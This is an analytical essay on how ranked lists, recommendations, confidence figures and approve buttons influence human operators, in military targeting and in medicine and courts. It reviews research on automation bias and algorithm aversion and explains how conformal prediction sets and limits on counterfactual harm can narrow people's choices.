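In the experiment on artificial intelligence, 246 people saw a biased ranking, and the number who held the favoured view rose from 124 to 155. That is an increase of 25%, or about 13 percentage points as a share of the group (from 50% to 63%). The increases for the other two topics were 31% and 18%. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) reported a larger shift of 39% in a replication that was part of a project with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Epstein worked on all of these studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

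Noticing bias may not protect people from it. Epstein and Li describe one of the 2015 experiments, with more than 2,000 Americans, in which the 8.6% who noticed the bias shifted even further than the rest. Those people may have noticed it because they read more of the biased pages, which would also explain their larger shift.

Repetition seems to strengthen the effect. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports an experiment with 202 people in which the number who intended to vote for the favoured candidate rose by 14.3% after one biased set of search results and by 22.6% after three. This may matter for an operator whose lists have the same built-in priorities on every shift.

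Participants in these studies knew little about the subject and learned about it from the ranked list. Experienced analysts usually have other knowledge to check a ranking against, but that knowledge protects them less if everything they know about a village or a suspect comes through the same system.

### Economists and a weekly email

Experts reading in their own field also favour the top of a list. Every Monday, the US National Bureau of Economic Research emails more than 23,000 subscribers the week's new economics papers, about 20 on average. During 2013 and 2014, the email listed papers in the order staff finished processing them, which had no clear connection with their quality.

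Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, in *It's Good to Be First*, compared 2,110 of these papers with others from the same week. The paper at the top received about 33% more views and 30% more downloads. In a similar sample from 2012 and 2013, the top paper received 27% more citations, although the data would fit anything from about 1% to 52%. Subscribers with university addresses were only slightly less affected than the rest.

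Being first appeared to help more in longer lists and less in July and August, when academics may be less busy. The last paper also got extra views, but the second did not clearly benefit. Feenberg and colleagues think the best explanation is that readers skim, looking at the most prominent places before something interrupts them. Position would have no effect if readers went through every title. There was also some sign of the gradual decline in views down the list that would occur if readers stopped at the first paper they found good enough.

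The study shows that expertise alone doesn't make people read to the end of a list, though an economist who overlooks a paper usually loses little. It does not show that subscribers misjudged papers they had read. The NBER has since begun randomising the order in each announcement. If every subscriber gets a different order, no paper has an advantage overall, but each subscriber may still favour whichever paper is listed first.

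### How the other options affect a choice

An option's appeal can also depend on which options appear next to it. Suppose a new plan, E, appears next to plans A and B, with a benefit of 0.8, a speed of 0.4 and a harm of 0.2. Plan E is slower and more harmful than plan B and has no greater benefit, so there is no reason to choose it over B. But it harms fewer people than plan A, so it is not worse than A in every respect.

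In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an option like plan E draws people towards the option that is clearly better than it, here plan B, even though E should make no difference to the choice between A and B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, or decoy effect. Participants in the study chose among products such as cars and restaurants. One explanation is that B's clear advantage over E gives people a reason to pick B when A and B are hard to compare.

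Later attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it appeared mainly when numbers described every feature of a product, and usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. That year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that most of their attempts to produce it had failed. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect a decoy to work on people who already have firm preferences or who fail to notice that one option is worse.

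All of this research concerns consumer goods. Decision-support screens may produce the same effect, because they often present options as rows of figures, the format in which it has appeared most consistently. But trained planners may have the firm preferences that protect against it. Designers can avoid the question by having the software remove any option that is worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, which doesn't require weighting the measures.

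Two studies offer weaker evidence about how neighbouring items affect choice. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of web search results, students who clicked in the top half chose results that the judges had rated lower, which the researchers call quality bias. But the reversal had moved many of the better results to the bottom half, so these students had poorer results to choose from and may not have lowered their standards. In the NBER emails, the second paper seemed to get fewer downloads when a highly cited author's paper came first, but this finding rests on only five weekly emails.

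### What carries over to trained staff

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, online volunteers and economists, and none had to choose a target. How well the results apply to officers depends on how long the list is and how much time the officers have.

If the list is too long for the staff to finish, its order determines whom they review, regardless of their training. The ten reviewers in the earlier example get through 160 cases a day, so they reach the person ranked 1,000th on the seventh day. If the commander wants results after three days, they will have reviewed only the top 480 of the 1,890 people on the list. This has the same effect as a stricter cut-off, although nobody decided to set one. High stakes change this only if they lead to more time or more reviewers.

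A commander with three plans will probably read all of them. The examination effect then largely disappears, but she may still tend to trust the top-ranked plan. The evidence for this tendency is weaker, since the Cornell students showed it strongly and the German students much less. Responsibility for people's lives gives a commander good reason to compare the plans carefully, but it may also make her reluctant to depart from the top-ranked one if she expects to have to explain her choice when things go wrong.

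Following the order is often sensible because the higher-ranked option is often better. In the second Cornell experiment, with Google's normal order, the judges preferred the first result to the second in 36 cases, preferred the second in 20 and rated the two equal in 29. The order of the NBER's emails had nothing to do with the papers' quality, so subscribers didn't have this reason to favour the first paper. A military ranking may draw on good information about speed and likely casualties, but it also depends on somebody's view of how much those casualties should count. An officer who picks plan A because it came first has accepted a weight of 0.2 for harm, perhaps without knowing it. If she could raise that weight to 0.4 and re-sort the list, plan B would move to the top.

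## How recommendations, confidence figures and the approve button affect judgement

Most decision-support screens list options in order, mark one as recommended, put a confidence figure or an explanation beside it, and offer a button to accept it, sometimes with a clock running. Each of these affects where the operator looks and how much work it takes to disagree.

Recommendations, confidence figures and the approve button can lead an ambulance dispatcher into automation bias. She makes an error of commission if she follows the system's wrong advice, such as sending the ambulance it recommends although the crew has just radioed about a flat tyre. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks something the system doesn't report, such as an ambulance missing from the screen. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's good advice in favour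 of their own worse judgement.

When an operator rejects a system's correct output, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was distrust or a badly designed display. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) classes this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) attributes the error to the display. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing, and the display did not show the rate of change in altitude, so they would have had to work it out mentally or on paper. Both accounts may be right, since people under stress easily discard information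 that takes effort to extract.

### A single highlighted recommendation

When a system highlights one option, the operator can check that option instead of comparing several. She can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to find a fault in the recommendation, choose something else and perhaps justify her choice to a superior.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how wrong recommendations affect radiologists' ratings. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

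| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. However, the table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not readers with and without AI, so some of the gap may come from right suggestions raising the scores. The AI was also simulated, and a real product that erred in 30% of cases would probably soon lose its users' trust.

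In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

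Experience partly protected readers in the first study and apparently fully protected them in the second, though the second result rests on only 30 readings per group. The tasks may explain some of the difference. An aneurysm alarm marks a spot on the scan, so an expert can look there and recognise a harmless variation in a blood vessel, whereas a suggested category for a whole mammogram doesn't show the reader where to check.

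*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This count includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone, so a fair estimate has to subtract the errors people make without help.

A recommendation can also change how sure people are without changing their answer. When residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their rating of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output, they gave mixed reasons, including that the output had shown them something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, their main reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. An officer who becomes surer of a target for that reason has no new evidence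 about it.

### Confidence figures and anchoring

Confidence figures can help an operator with little time decide which cases need attention. If somebody has checked the figures against outcomes, the operator can approve cases at 99% quickly and study those at 60% carefully.

One confidence figure may also combine several judgements. Suppose the software assigns a 95% probability that a vehicle is a tank and a 90% probability that any tank in that place is hostile. Multiplying the two gives about 86% for "hostile tank". An operator who sees only the 86% cannot tell that most of the doubt is about whose tank it is, which she might settle by radioing a neighbouring unit.

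People do not always adjust to what they are told about a system's reliability. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

Figures can affect judgement through anchoring, the pull of a first figure or suggestion on a later judgement. In a well-known 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number had nothing to do with the question.

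A casualty estimate on a targeting screen is better evidence than the number from a rigged wheel, so it is often reasonable for a planner to stay close to it. Anchoring becomes a problem when she has reason to think the estimate is wrong and corrects it too little. If the screen estimates three civilian casualties and she then learns that another family has moved in, she may raise the estimate to five when a fresh one would have been nine. In the typical display that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, every target on the ranked list has a confidence level and a collateral damage estimate, so the analyst sees the software's figures before she has formed her own.

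### Explanations

Evidence is inconsistent on whether explanations help operators tell good advice from bad. According to a research abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations made Israeli military personnel less averse to a targeting system's advice and more thoughtful in judging it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies that associate more elaborate explanations with stronger over-reliance. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares studies across settings and finds that the effects of explanations and uncertainty estimates are often mixed.

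Some of this inconsistency probably comes from calling very different things explanations. An explanation such as "He phoned a known commander on Tuesday" makes a recommendation easier to check because it gives an analyst a specific claim to look up. A chart of the features that contributed most to a score shows why the software produced that score, but not whether the man is a fighter, so it may only make the recommendation look better supported.

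### Defaults, vetoes and countdowns

A default is what happens if the person does nothing. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested how defaults affect choices by asking 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose without a default, 79% said yes. Changing the answer took a single click, so effort alone can't explain the result. People may also have taken the default as a hint about what was normal or recommended.

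If the operator is distracted or undecided, a system with an approve button does nothing, while a system with a veto (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) acts. Moving from approval to veto therefore reverses the effect of inattention, even if the screen looks almost the same.

A countdown also limits which checks are possible. An operator who needs 30 seconds to compare a radar track with a flight plan cannot finish within a ten-second veto window. She can only go by her first impression or her general trust in the machine. If three alerts arrive together, she has about three seconds for each.

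During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings writes that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, that their displays were confusing and often wrong, and that they lacked training for such a complex system. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, add that the organisation's established practice favoured the automated settings. With so many failures at once, nobody can say whether a longer countdown would have saved the aircraft. But crews who had learned to leave the automation on had little reason to use the ten seconds to make their own decision.

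A countdown may be defensible against an incoming missile, where waiting for approval can get the crew killed, but it is harder to justify when the target is a building that will still be there in an hour.

### Experiments with soldiers and officers

The two experiments described in the abstract on Schneier on Security come closest to real targeting. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses, and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They report strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially where the expected collateral damage was high.

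This seems to contradict the officers who described approving Lavender's output almost automatically. But participants in an experiment have no commander demanding more targets and no queue of cases, and they know researchers are watching. Someone who refuses a strike that would kill many civilians may also object to the deaths rather than the algorithm. To tell which, researchers need to know whether the same people would accept the same strike if a human analyst recommended it.

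Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 members of the general public, all adults, in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

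They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, and learn its limits as they find out more.

However, changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because much of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. As one would expect if they were acting sensibly, those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more often (over 25% of the time) than those with a perfect score (18%).

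In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, where the picture had enough detail to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

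The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whereas the young civilians hardly reacted to the description. This suggests that the cadets were using the information about reliability. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped, though they accept that they can't prove it. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians, and adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove that advantage. The two surveys were also three years apart, and in that time many people learned from using chatbots that AI makes mistakes.

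Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds and civilians in 45%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures probably exaggerate aversion. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice. The 44% comes from 516 rounds, so the count seems to include rounds where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept her answer did not reject the advice.

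The experiment did not test errors of omission. This is a serious gap for targeting because the operator may need to notice a family that the software has not reported.

Studies of senior officers have mostly been surveys of trust. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, people judge descriptions whose features vary at random, so the researcher can work out how much each feature influences their judgement. The officers' trust in AI for strategic deliberations depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko reported that service members were generally sceptical about teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power.

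These officers did not simply trust whatever was called AI, but people's stated trust in AI does not reliably predict whether they follow its advice. In the nine-country survey, people who trusted AI more changed their answers more often. However, in the comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues found no significant link between people's views of AI and whether they followed wrong advice.

### Judges with a risk score

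The best evidence from real decisions comes from American courts. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, based on the defendant's age and criminal history. Local rules turn the score into a recommendation for release or cash bail. In two field trials, judges saw the score only in randomly selected cases.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge's decision matched the AI recommendation on cash bail in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see it, and agreement was 5.6 percentage points higher when the judge did. The share of cases with cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, because the recommendation shifted some decisions towards bail and others towards release.

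Showing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The score on its own tended to be less accurate than the judge, mainly because it recommended bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The judge often disagreed with the score, and would have made more mistakes by always following it.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the score. They imposed cash bail where the score recommended release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1% when they did. Overall agreement with the score rose from about 42% to 48%, close to the change in Wisconsin. Several researchers worked on both trials, but the judges were different, and those in Wisconsin had started out more lenient than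 the score.

A shift of about six points matters to the defendants, but it is far smaller than the drop in the mammography experiment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Why the results differ

The judges could read the criminal history themselves, so they had most of the relevant facts without the score. Experts often ignore advice that adds little. Sivaraman and colleagues note that highly trained users frequently complain about systems that flag irrelevant cases or ones they already know about. They also note that doctors have not adopted any of the systems that recommend treatments for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A targeting analyst is in a weaker position when a system gives her a name after combining thousands of phone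 records, because she cannot repeat that work.

The timing of the advice probably matters too. In the aircraft task, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. In the mammography experiment, the readers saw the suggestion while they were deciding.

People tend to rely more on automated systems when their workload is high or the task is difficult. Cummings describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants watched gauges while doing a tracking task. Of 40 people, 39 followed wrong automated directives even though they could have checked them against other indications. Figliè and colleagues cite several studies that link harder tasks to greater over-reliance.

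A more accurate system can make automation bias worse. If a check takes ten minutes and one suggestion in ten is wrong, the operator finds an error for every 100 minutes of checking, on average. If one in 100 is wrong, it takes her nearly 17 hours. After weeks of finding nothing, most people will check less. Consistent with this, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Checking less may be reasonable when errors do little harm, but preventing a rare error that would kill a family can justify many hours of checks that find nothing.

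Feedback can correct misplaced trust if it arrives. A pilot who follows bad navigation advice soon sees the wrong coastline. A judge who jails someone and a lender who turns down an applicant get no such correction, and an officer who approves a strike may not get one either.

Finally, what an organisation holds people accountable for affects their judgement. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues with simulated flights, which Cummings also reports, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both commission and omission. Accountability could have the opposite effect if only those who overrule the machine have to explain themselves, because agreeing would then be safest for an operator's career, whatever she thinks of the advice.

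### What approval rates can show

Critics often say that people merely rubber-stamp a system's output, and point to how often they approve it. But an approval rate combines the quality of the system with the care of the reviewer:

approval rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of suggestions that are right, a is the share of right suggestions the reviewer approves, and b is the share of wrong ones she approves. The table shows two invented offices that each handle 1,000 suggestions.

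| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 950 | 700 |
| Wrong suggestions | 50 | 300 |
| Right suggestions approved | 940 | 690 |
| Wrong suggestions approved | 10 | 260 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |

The two reviewers have identical approval rates, but the careless one lets through 26 times as many errors. Inspecting the rejected cases would not reveal the difference, because each reviewer rejected 50 suggestions and was right about 40 of them. An inspector would have to examine a sample of the approved cases. A run of clicks on "accept", like the one a Maven Smart System user reportedly made, is also ambiguous without knowing how good the suggestions were.

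Figliè and colleagues list several tests for excessive reliance. One is whether people accept more suggestions than the system gets right. The second office fails this test, since its reviewer approves 95% of suggestions from a system that is right 70% of the time. But a reviewer who approved 700 of the 1,000 suggestions at random would pass, because the approval rate would match the system's accuracy, and would still let through about 210 errors. A better test compares how often people accept wrong suggestions with how often they accept right ones, but it requires a reliable record of which were which, and an army at war often doesn't have one.

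The pretrial trials avoided part of this problem by recording what judges decided without the recommendation. In Wisconsin, the judge's decisions matched the score in about 75% of cases with the score shown, compared with 70% without it. Someone who knew only the first figure might wrongly think that the score was largely deciding the cases. The mammography researchers planted wrong suggestions and counted how many were accepted. An army could use either method in exercises. It could also add known errors to a list in operational use, provided it removed them before anyone acted on them.

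Review times are also informative, because they limit what a person can have read. If opening a file and comparing two sources takes at least three minutes, an officer who approves a recommendation in 20 seconds, the time one officer reported for Lavender, cannot have made that check. Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, based on a later Washington Post investigation. The system's logs could show how long reviews took if they recorded when an officer opened each file and when she approved it.

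## When forbidding some options improves human decisions

The radiologists, cadets and judges in the earlier experiments were free to ignore the system's advice, so they had to work out when to trust it. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany and Cornell University proposed a way to avoid this in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022). Their system removes the least likely answers and makes the person choose from the rest, so she no longer has to judge when to trust it.

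Some experts already work under limits like this. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives the example of pilots, whose aircraft have automated systems that stop them from taking certain actions.

Conformal prediction lets designers set in advance how often the system removes the right option. An ordinary cut-off also removes options, but with no guarantee of how often it removes the right one.

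### How conformal prediction builds the list

Conformal prediction produces a prediction set, a short list of answers built to contain the right one with a stated probability. It works with almost any model that scores the possible answers. The designers choose α, the share of cases in which they accept a list without the right answer. If α is 0.1, the list's coverage, or how often it contains the right answer, should be at least 90%.

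Suppose a classifier identifies vehicles in pictures. The designers hold back 99 pictures that they did not use in training and whose right answers they know. These form the calibration set. For each one, they calculate an error score, here in the form that *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) uses:

s = 1 − the probability the classifier gave to the right answer

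They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. If that score is 0.80, the list for a new picture includes every answer with an error score of 0.80 or less, meaning those the classifier considers at least 20% likely. If the classifier rates a blurred picture as 55% truck, 30% car, 10% tank and 5% bus, the list is "truck, car". If it rates a sharp picture as 97% truck, the list is just "truck".

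If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, the error score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the scores. In 90 of those places the score is within the threshold, so the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, because its higher error scores raise the threshold and make the lists longer.

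However, the 90% is an average over all cases. If one picture in 20 shows an ambulance, the lists could contain the right answer for only 40% of ambulances and 93% of other vehicles, and coverage would still be just over 90%.

It is also an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. With only nine pictures, the guaranteed average is still 90%, but about one in seven such calibration sets would give a true coverage below 80%. With 99 pictures, fewer than one in 100 would. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for calibration sets of any size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on ones that are too small.

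### When a shorter list helps

Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time. She now has to choose from lists that include the right answer 90% of the time, and when it is included, she picks it 85% of the time. Her overall accuracy rises to 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%, because the lists remove wrong answers she might otherwise have picked, and this outweighs the 10% of cases in which she is certain to be wrong.

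If she still picks the right answer 85% of the time when it is on the list, the gain disappears when coverage falls to 82.4%, because 0.824 × 0.85 is about 70%. In practice, how often she picks correctly from the list also depends on its length. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives a medical example in which the list contains two diseases at a 95% confidence level. A higher confidence level would require a longer list, which would bring back wrong answers. The table uses invented figures to show how this might work for the same person.

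| Coverage | How often she picks the right answer when it is listed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% | 67.2% |
| 80% | 90% | 72.0% |
| 90% | 85% | 76.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 76.0% |
| 100% (every answer listed) | 70% | 70.0% |

A list of options doesn't improve a person's decisions if it is so short that it leaves out the right answer too often, or if it includes every option.

The person also has to be able to tell the remaining answers apart. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme cases. If 90% of lists include the right answer, an expert who always recognises it would be right 90% of the time, while someone who guesses at random from lists of three would be right 30% of the time. A plain list doesn't show which of its answers are more likely, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person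 to use one is not well defined.

Unlike the single highlighted answer that misled so many of the radiologists, a list can include the right answer even when the model's best guess is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the prediction set did so in 79.7% of such cases. For one breast cancer patient, the set listed three possible subtypes, which showed that she needed another test before doctors chose a treatment. The 79.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how long the lists were, because a list of nearly every subtype would contain the right one whatever the model had learned.

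### Binding and optional lists

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether people do better when they must choose from an AI system's list of options. They recruited 2,751 people online, who gave 194,407 answers about distorted pictures of everyday objects and animals in 16 categories. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

In the strict version of the system, participants could choose only from the list, while the lenient version added an "Other" option that let them choose any remaining category. The strict version produced higher accuracy at every competitive value of α.

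Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by noting that, in the lenient version, people found the right answer outside the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of those wrong answers came from the list, a mistake people can also make in the strict version. Overall accuracy is better evidence, and it suggests that the "Other" option led people to miss more right answers than it helped them find.

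Lists can be useful without being binding. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) presents evidence that people can use prediction sets effectively. The participants in the strict and lenient versions were paid online workers looking at pictures of chairs and bears, and an expert with years of experience may be better at recognising when the right answer is missing.

### The wildfire game

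Many decisions come in a series where each choice affects the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested binding lists on such decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They asked 1,600 people to play ten games each, in which the player tries to stop a forest fire.

The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may spread from the others to their healthy neighbours, more easily where there are more trees. A tile burns for three steps if the player doesn't put it out. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

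An AI trained on 150,000 simulated games scores each burning tile by how useful it would be to put it out. The software rescales these scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A tile stays available if

its score + W ≥ the best score − ε

Here ε sets how much freedom the player has, and W is a small random boost. The software fades the other tiles, and the player cannot select them. Suppose four tiles score 1.00, 0.95, 0.89 and 0, and ε is 0.10. The first two are always available, and the last never is. The third falls short by 0.01, but the boost the researchers used makes it available about one time in three.

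The boost ensures that a small change in ε has only a small effect on average results, so designers can search for the best ε without trying every value. The search uses a bandit algorithm, which divides its trials between learning about different values of ε and concentrating on the promising ones. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tries the midpoint of each half in a few games. It then drops any part with clearly worse results, halves what remains and plays more games there.

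Straitouri and colleagues tested this search on results they had already collected, and one of the runs they show had a budget of 30,000 trials. An organisation would struggle to get its staff to repeat a real task that many times.

At ε = 1, players can choose any burning tile, so they are effectively deciding alone. At ε = 0, they can usually choose only the AI's favourite. Players did best at an ε of around 0.1, outperforming people alone by 29.65% and the AI alone by 2.31%. Several other values also beat both.

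These percentages refer to the number of tiles that catch fire, with later losses counting slightly less. If people alone lost 40 tiles, players with the system would lose about 28.1 and the AI alone about 28.8. The AI alone therefore achieves about 94% of the improvement. The system's advantage over the AI alone was statistically significant, but the researchers seem to have picked the best range of ε from the same games they used to measure that advantage, which tends to exaggerate a small difference.

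Surprisingly, people who played much worse than the AI could still improve on it. One likely reason is that the AI is poor at ranking tiles with similar scores. If the player can choose only among those tiles, her mistakes do little harm and her good ideas can help.

The researchers expect people to be especially valuable when they know something the software doesn't, such as what a patient has just told her doctor. But the same knowledge may point to an option the software has removed.

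### Counterfactual harm

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) accept that prediction sets can help, citing a study in which a Google tool of this kind improved the diagnosis of skin conditions in one of every eight to ten cases. However, a system also causes counterfactual harm when it leads a person to answer wrongly who would have been right alone.

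The earlier example shows how a higher average can hide this. The table lays out 1,000 cases with 90% coverage, assuming that the person would do equally well alone whether or not the right answer is on the list.

| | Right answer listed (900 cases) | Right answer removed (100 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when working alone | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Right when using the list | 765 | 0 | 765 |

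With the list, she gets 135 cases right that she would have got wrong alone, and gets 70 wrong that she would have got right. If the cases that confuse the classifier also confuse her, she might have got only 30 of the last 100 right alone. Counterfactual harm would then fall from 7% of all cases to 3%, but accuracy alone would not show the difference, because she would still get 700 right alone and 765 with the list.

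To estimate the harm, Straitouri and colleagues assume that anyone who would find the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that still contains it. Under this assumption, the system causes harm only when it removes the right answer. Designers can calculate that harm before anyone uses the system, using records of what people decided alone. But nobody can test the assumption, because the same person would have to meet the same case twice with everything else unchanged.

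A weaker assumption is that shorter lists help people on average, as long as they contain the right answer. Researchers can test this, and the experiment with 2,751 people supported it except for easy pictures. But the assumption gives only a range for the harm. In the example, the lower bound is still 7%. A list that contains the right answer might also confuse some people who would have been right alone, but under this assumption it must help at least as many others. It can help at most 270 people, because only that many would have been wrong alone with the right answer on the list, so the upper bound is 34%.

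Designers can also set a limit on the harm. Under the stronger assumption, they take n past cases and count those in which the person answered correctly without help but the list would have removed her answer. They lengthen the lists until (count + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is within the limit. With a limit of 1% and 199 cases, the count can be at most one. With fewer than 99 cases, the result is above 1% even if the count is zero.

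When the researchers applied this to the distorted pictures, every system that removed any answers caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded the 1% limit. Designers therefore had to choose between more correct answers overall and fewer cases where the system made a person's answer worse.

This measure treats all mistakes as equally bad. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, show why that matters in medicine, where a set can contain the right diagnosis and still lead to a harmful action. They added a penalty for harmful actions in severe cases and tested it on existing medical images. For chest X-rays, the share of abnormal cases that received no action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. But the average loss from decisions, as measured by their model, tripled because the system more often chose cautious actions that patients didn't need.

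In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) have the person list the answers she considers plausible before the system produces its own set. The system must rarely drop the right answer if she listed it, and must usually add it if she missed it. In simulated medical diagnoses and a study of people solving picture puzzles, the system kept both kinds of error at the levels the researchers had set. Getting the person's answers first protects her own ideas better than showing her a list before she has formed any. But the system adjusts itself by learning the right answer after each case, and in many decisions the right answer never becomes known.

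### Which targeting judgements could use such lists

The picture and wildfire experiments had a clear measure of success, new cases that resembled the old ones, and results researchers could score. Some targeting judgements meet these conditions more fully than others.

| Judgement | Is there a clear measure of success? | Do new cases resemble old ones? | Can anyone score the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
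| What type of vehicle is this? | Yes | Until the enemy changes its equipment or camouflage | Often |
| How many people are in this building? | Yes | Doubtful, because war changes where people shelter | Sometimes |
| Does this man belong to an armed group? | Only with an agreed definition | Doubtful | Seldom |
| Which plan is best? | Only with agreed weights | Often not | Only for the plan carried out |
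| Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | No | Often not | No |

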